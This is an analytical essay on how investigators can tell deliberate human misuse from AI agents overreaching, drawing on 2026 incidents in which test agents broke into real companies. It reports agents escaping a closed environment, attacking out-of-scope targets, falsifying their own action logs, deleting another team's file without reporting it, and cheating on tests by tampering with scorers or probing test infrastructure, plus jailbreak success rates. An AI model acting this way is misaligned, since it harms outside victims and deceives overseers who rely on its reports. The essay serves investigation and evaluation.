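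Critics can also argue that strict liability would discourage laboratories from looking for past incidents. Anthropic found its first three incidents by searching its own records, and two of the three victims hadn't noticed anything. A company that had to pay for every break-in it uncovered would have a reason to search less thoroughly. Negligence claims create some of the same incentive, though, and lawmakers could reduce it by requiring searches and penalizing laboratories more for incidents they hide.

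The case for strict liability is much stronger in civil law than in criminal law. Compensation puts the cost on the company that took the risk. Imprisoning Ana for an escape she took every reasonable step to prevent would be unjust and wouldn't make her more careful. The CFAA already punishes some people for damage they neither intended nor foresaw, but only if they broke in intentionally. A new offence of recklessly releasing a dangerous agent would fill the gap Mishcon de Reya identifies, and it wouldn't punish careful people. Prosecutors would still have to prove that someone recognised the risk, so they would need the laboratory's internal alerts and messages.

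## Which evidence separates misuse from overreach

Outsiders usually see a laboratory's alerts and messages late, if at all. But the victim of a break-in has to decide within hours whether to call the police, and a government may have to decide whether a foreign state is spying on it. Both must rely on the clues they already have, so they need to know which of those would look different if nobody had wanted the attack.

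### Escape, accidental connection and deliberate access

Ciaran Martin, the founding chief executive of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, complains in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that people have treated the test incidents as if they were all the same. He separates them by how the agents reached the internet. OpenAI's agents escaped from a closed environment by finding their own way out. Anthropic's and Meta's models had an accidental connection that nobody had noticed. The UK's AISI deliberately gave its agents access.

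Meta confirmed its incident on 5 August 2026. According to CTV News, Meta said that Irregular, the outside tester also involved in Anthropic's incidents, had misconfigured an evaluation, which gave a Meta model internet access. The model then exploited a vulnerability in another company's service. In *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, Mann identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and cites a person familiar with the matter who said it also changed the victim's internal systems, which would be more serious than only looking around in them. Meta didn't explain in its statement what the model took its target to be.

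Google had a similar incident in May, also in a test run by Irregular, but the public learned of it only in September. According to a news report quoted by Willison, a Gemini model entered the systems of three companies, once by guessing passwords and twice with credentials it found in a public repository. Google said the model stopped each time it identified the company as real. Google had known about the break-ins since July but didn't think they warranted disclosure. OpenAI disclosed another case involving Irregular, in which the fictional target of an exercise had the same name as a real website.

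Martin's distinction is useful for deciding what to fix. An escape is also evidence about the model, which had to defeat a barrier rather than just use a connection left open by accident. But the distinction doesn't separate overreach from misuse, because no person wanted the break-ins in any of these cases, including AISI's, where the testers had opened the connection on purpose.

A monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and the staff who received it let the test continue. Martin's claim that the common failure was also a lack of monitoring is therefore a little too simple.

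### The main cases compared

| Case | What people wanted | What the operators authorised | Safeguards | What the model appeared to recognise | Harm | Who held the decisive records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage with Claude Code, 2025 | Intelligence | The break-ins | On, but the operators lied to get past them | Unclear, because of the lies | A handful of break-ins and stolen data | Anthropic |
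| Binance theft, 2026 | Money | The theft | Unclear | Unclear | $6.3 billion stolen | Binance |
| Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5, 2026 | To test the safeguards | No attack on an outsider | On, partly bypassed | Unclear | None | Amazon and Anthropic |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, 2026 | A test result | Attacks on assigned targets | Classifiers off | Many agents wrote that the attack was out of scope | Stolen credentials and private code | OpenAI, with Hugging Face's logs |
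| Anthropic's four incidents, 2026 | A test result | Attacks on fictional targets, with no list of what was in scope | Classifiers off | Some took real systems for simulated ones, but Opus 4.7 knew its target was real | Break-ins and copied personal data | Anthropic |
| AISI's test, 2026 | A test result | An attack on a simulated network, with internet access | Classifiers off | Mixed, with bad reasons for thinking a real person was simulated | No known lasting harm | AISI |
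| Meta's Muse Spark, 2026 | A test result | A test without internet access | Unclear | Unclear | A break-in and reported changes to internal systems | Meta and Irregular |
| Google's Gemini, 2026 | A test result | A hacking exercise | Unclear | That the companies were real, once it was inside | Three break-ins, harmless according to Google | Google and Irregular |

Missing safeguards are not a sign of an accident, although the two go together in several of these cases. A criminal running an open-weight model has no classifiers either.

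The victim almost never held the decisive records. In most of the accidents, the organisation that caused the harm held them, and it also had the strongest reason to prefer one explanation. Meta's incident is classed as an accident mainly because Meta described it as one. Its account is believable, since other developers reported similar trouble with the same tester, but an investigator would still want to see Irregular's configuration records.

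### Weighing a clue with odds

A clue separates two explanations if it is much more likely under one than under the other. Its likelihood ratio measures this:

likelihood ratio = (chance of seeing the clue if nobody wanted the attack) ÷ (chance of seeing it if a person directed the attack)

Dividing the prior odds that a person directed the attack by this ratio gives the updated odds. A clue with a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, however dramatic it looks.

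All the numbers in this example are invented. A company finds an intruder in its systems and, from experience, puts the odds that a person is directing the attack at 99 to 1. It then learns that the intruder looked only for material about AI tests. Suppose 50% of escaped test agents would do that but only 1% of human-directed intruders would, a ratio of 50. The company later traces the intruder to a laboratory's test system. Suppose every escaped agent would leave such a trace but only 0.1% of human-directed intruders would, a ratio of 1,000.

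- Before either clue, the odds are 99 to 1, a 99% chance that a person directed the attack.
- After the search for test material, they are 99 ÷ 50 = 1.98 to 1, a chance of about 66%.
- After the trace, they are 1.98 ÷ 1,000 ≈ 0.002 to 1, a chance of about 0.2%.

The interest in test material is strong evidence of overreach, but a human attacker is still the more likely explanation until the company has the trace. This is roughly why Hugging Face was right to suspect a crime at first. Its real case was also less clear than the example. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the five test-related datasets were only the customer content that Hugging Face identified, and that the intruders also reached operational metadata. They also took credentials and source code, which a thief would want, so a ratio of 50 would have been too high.

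Dividing by both ratios is valid only if the clues are independent among human-directed attacks. They probably aren't, because people who want to steal test answers tend to work in AI, and some of them have access to a laboratory's test system. If 5% of these thieves would leave a trace to a laboratory, instead of 0.1%, the ratio for the trace falls from 1,000 to 20. The final odds become 1.98 ÷ 20 ≈ 0.1 to 1, or about a 9% chance that a person directed the attack. An accident is still much more likely, but 9% is too high for the police to close the case.

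If two logs both contain the network name of one server, they are close to being one clue, and counting them separately makes the conclusion look far more certain than it is. An attacker who wanted a break-in to pass for an accident could also plant several clues at once.

The starting odds also matter, and they are changing. Pazzanese (2026) writes in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* that agents from four large developers broke into hundreds of company and government systems in 2026. A company that started at 9 to 1 instead of 99 to 1 would be at 0.18 to 1 after finding the interest in test material. That is a 15% chance that a person was behind the attack, so the company would draw the opposite conclusion from the same clue. Nobody knows the right starting odds, partly because companies don't disclose every accident. Google's accident would have stayed secret if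 a newspaper hadn't asked about it.

### Ranking the evidence

Real investigators can't put exact ratios on their clues, but they can put the clues in a sensible order. For the question of whether a person wanted the attack, the order is roughly this:

1. Instructions and approvals. A record of somebody choosing a victim and approving the break-in is about as good as evidence gets. A record of the whole task, showing that the operator asked for something else, is nearly as good in the other direction. An investigator needs the full record, though, because an attacker can set up a job weeks in advance and give no orders on the day.
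2. Configuration records. These show what the operator connected, which tools the agent had and what the test was supposed to contain. They are the best evidence of an accident, particularly if someone wrote them before anything went wrong. They can't exclude an insider who disguised an attack as a test.
3. Use of the proceeds. Ransom demands and days of laundering show that somebody wanted the money. Finding no such activity shows much less, since a spy may keep stolen data for years without using it.
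4. Account history. An account that has gone after one company after another looks different from one that has spent a year on ordinary programming. But attackers use stolen accounts, and a new account has no history.
5. The choice of targets and data. A consistent pattern, such as chemical manufacturers and ministries in several countries, suggests a plan. A single odd target doesn't.
6. Speed, skill and concealment. These discriminate poorly, because deliberate attacks and accidents have both shown all of them.

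Use of the proceeds would rank higher as evidence if it appeared sooner, but investigators often have to act before anyone has tried to sell anything. A mere attempt to get money is also weaker evidence of misuse than it seems. During one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos 5 looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number.

A government victim is also weaker evidence of espionage than it used to be, because overreaching agents can affect government systems too. Willison quotes a New York Times report that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a form on the US State Department's website. The department processed none of them. A security team that saw only the strange automated traffic could easily have first suspected a foreign intelligence service.

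By a rough calculation, concealment does little to separate misuse from overreach. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, and 25 of them (57%) involved both overreach and deception. Even if every deliberate attacker hid their tracks, concealment would be only about 1.8 times as common in deliberate attacks as in these incidents (1 ÷ 0.57). That would raise the odds of a deliberate attack only from 99 to 1 to about 174 to 1. The 57% is only a rough guide, because the catalogue isn't a random sample and covers more than break-ins, but the true figure would have to be very low for concealment to be strong evidence of misuse.

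Speed mostly shows that software did the work, both in the 2025 espionage campaign and at Hugging Face, so it does little to separate misuse from overreach. Skill has the same limitation, because a model has the same skills whether someone is misusing it or it is overreaching.

The list leaves out the model's own reasoning because statements such as "this is out of scope" are evidence about the model, not about what its operators wanted. An agent's records of its actions also need checking against records kept by someone else, since some of OpenAI's agents falsified theirs.

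### What reruns add

Rerunning the task with different authorisation gives the best evidence of a model's propensity to overreach. If the model nearly always stops when told that the target is off limits, the original instructions were probably a large part of the problem. AISI and Anthropic both found that Mythos 5 often continued after learning facts that should have stopped it, and that a blunt order worked much better. Establishing whether a person wanted the original attack requires other evidence.

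Those reruns concerned a few incidents and mostly one company's models. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested the effect of changing the instructions on 22 models. Each model attempted 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions, and the researchers checked all 1,518 attempts for cheating, such as searching the web for published solutions or reading the flag from the test's own files. The cheating rate was 33.0% with the ordinary instructions and 8.5% with the harshest ones, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure.

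Clear rules prevented about three quarters of the cheating. Eight models still passed exercises by cheating under the harshest rules, and the remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test's infrastructure, which is more worrying. In four models the rules seemed to increase cheating. That may be partly chance, because the 1,518 records cover only one attempt at each exercise per model and set of instructions, and a single extra cheat changes a model's rate by more than four percentage points.

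Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute puts more weight on how people set up the task. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she told Scientific American, and she thinks talk of AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions behind these incidents. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, in effect disagrees. He says agents from several developers keep choosing routes their operators hadn't authorised, even though the developers have a strong financial incentive to prevent it. Researchers can settle this by giving different models the same task, since the models would behave alike if the set-up explained everything.

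On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repetitions of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. In one run, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

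| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The order near the top is uncertain because the margin of error for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, but the difference between 4% and 60% is not in doubt. Two of Google's models are also very far apart, so knowing which company made a model isn't enough to predict how it behaves.

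These rates measure cheating on ordinary work, not attacks on strangers. GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model, tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of AISI's simulations, but the two tests are too different to show how much OpenAI improved its models in between. Gray Swan pays for its public evaluations itself, but it also sells private ones to developers.

A model's cheating rate can also depend on the agents around it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A low cheating rate among agents tested one at a time may therefore be weak evidence about a system like OpenAI's, where hundreds of agents had found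 a shared message board.

A model's tendency to overstep helps an investigator estimate, before weighing other evidence, whether a break-in was an accident. An unexplained break-in is somewhat more likely to be an accident if the model often oversteps than if it rarely does. The tendency matters much less for judging the risk of criminal misuse, because a criminal doesn't need the model to overstep. A perfectly obedient model with no safeguards would score very well on a test for cheating, but it would also do whatever its owner asked, including carrying out a cyberattack.

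Gray Swan measures resistance to malicious users separately. A single attempt to get forbidden help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% against Gemini 4 Neon. In its comparable test for biological weapons, the rates were 2.9% and 6.2%. These figures don't cover cyberattacks, so they can't show how well the models' safeguards would stop someone trying to break into a computer.

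### How an accident can prove misuse capability

If a model has broken into a company by accident, it can also do so when a person wants it to, because the steps are no harder. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) drew this conclusion within hours of OpenAI's announcement, adding that it holds particularly when developers remove the safeguards.

How much an accidental break-in proves depends on how hard it was. Google's model guessed passwords and used credentials that anyone could have found, and criminals did both long before language models existed. OpenAI's agents found unknown flaws and combined them over several days. Woodward, an expert quoted by Scientific American, thought the agents stood out for their ability to combine several vulnerabilities and keep going, though they had not invented a new method of hacking.

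An attacker may also be able to do more with a model than an accident reveals. Google's model stopped when it recognised a real company. That is evidence of restraint, but weak evidence of how far the model could have gone, because a criminal would have told it to continue or hidden that the victim was real.

But capability is only the upper limit of the threat, according to the Combating Terrorism Center, a research institute at West Point. Within that limit, the threat depends mostly on access, meaning what the model will do, for whom and on what pretext. OpenAI's agents had a great deal of computing power and no classifiers to get past, so the attack on Hugging Face shows that a very well-equipped attacker could do the same, but not whether an ordinary one could.

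### Tests of what an ordinary attacker could do

Evaluators could answer that with three changes to the usual hacking test.

Testers could leave the safeguards on and use the product as sold, through an ordinary account, with the provider's monitoring running and its staff free to ban them. They would report how many hours of expert time and how many banned accounts it took to get the model to complete an attack. A jailbreak that gets one forbidden answer isn't enough, because an attack needs many answers in a row and each gives the provider another chance to notice. For an open-weight model, the fair test is without safeguards, since users can remove them.

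Tests could also limit the budget to what attackers have. A test might report separately what a model achieves for $500, $20,000 and $1 million, as illustrative budgets for a teenager, a criminal gang and a government. Mythos Preview's search of OpenBSD cost under $20,000, which a gang could already afford, though Anthropic's researchers had no safeguards to get past and knew how to set up the work.

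The most informative change would be to randomly assign people to attack the same simulated target with or without the model. The group without it should still have search engines, standard hacking tools and a good open-weight model, because real attackers have all of those. Otherwise, the measured benefit of the new model would include help that is already free.

Such a trial needs few participants if the model makes a large difference and many if it makes a small one. Suppose 10% of novices succeed without the model. If 40% succeed with it, a trial with about 30 people per group has an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance. If only 15% succeed with it, the trial needs almost 700 per group to have the same chance. A small trial that finds no difference is therefore evidence against a large effect, but it can't rule out a modest one, which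 could still matter a lot if thousands of criminals benefited from it.

Evaluators would also need to look at how people succeeded. In Kouremetis's study, models passed 41.5% of the exercises on average with ordinary instructions, but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Passes that relied on copying a published solution from the web exaggerate the danger, because that solution would be useless against a new target. An unexpected way into the target would still help an attacker if it works on a real system, even if the test's designers had another route in mind.

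### Predictions about a major attack

Controlled tests can't show whether anyone will use these models to do serious harm. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major terrorist attack using AI may happen, whether by cyber, biological or chemical means. Casper told Pazzanese that "major" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage.

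One prediction is that the attackers will probably use either an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards. An attack through a closed model with strong safeguards would count against this. But almost any safeguards will look poor after a successful attack, so the prediction can't be refuted unless "poor" is defined in advance. Evaluators could do this by rating each model beforehand, for example by the hours testers needed to break it.

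The definition also depends on motive, so applying it requires the same evidence as any other case. The Binance theft cost about six times the billion-dollar threshold, and the attackers used an AI tool. But the FBI blames thieves working for North Korea, and stealing money isn't terrorism in the ordinary sense. If Ori Segal is right that the attackers could have managed without a model of their own, it is also doubtful that AI "enabled" the theft. An accident that killed 60 people wouldn't count either, because no terrorist would have intended it.

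Predictions about how the first attack will happen can't be tested until one occurs. If none happens for years, that will be mild evidence against the worry in general, but it won't show whether the predicted route was right. Smaller crimes can provide an earlier test, because if the prediction is right, serious attacks below the threshold should also come disproportionately from open-weight and weakly protected models. Anthropic's September 2026 report fits this so far, since the malicious hacking it found involved Anthropic's less restricted models and none of it involved Fable or Mythos. However, the report covers only Anthropic's own customers, and the company can't see what people do with open-weight models on their own machines.
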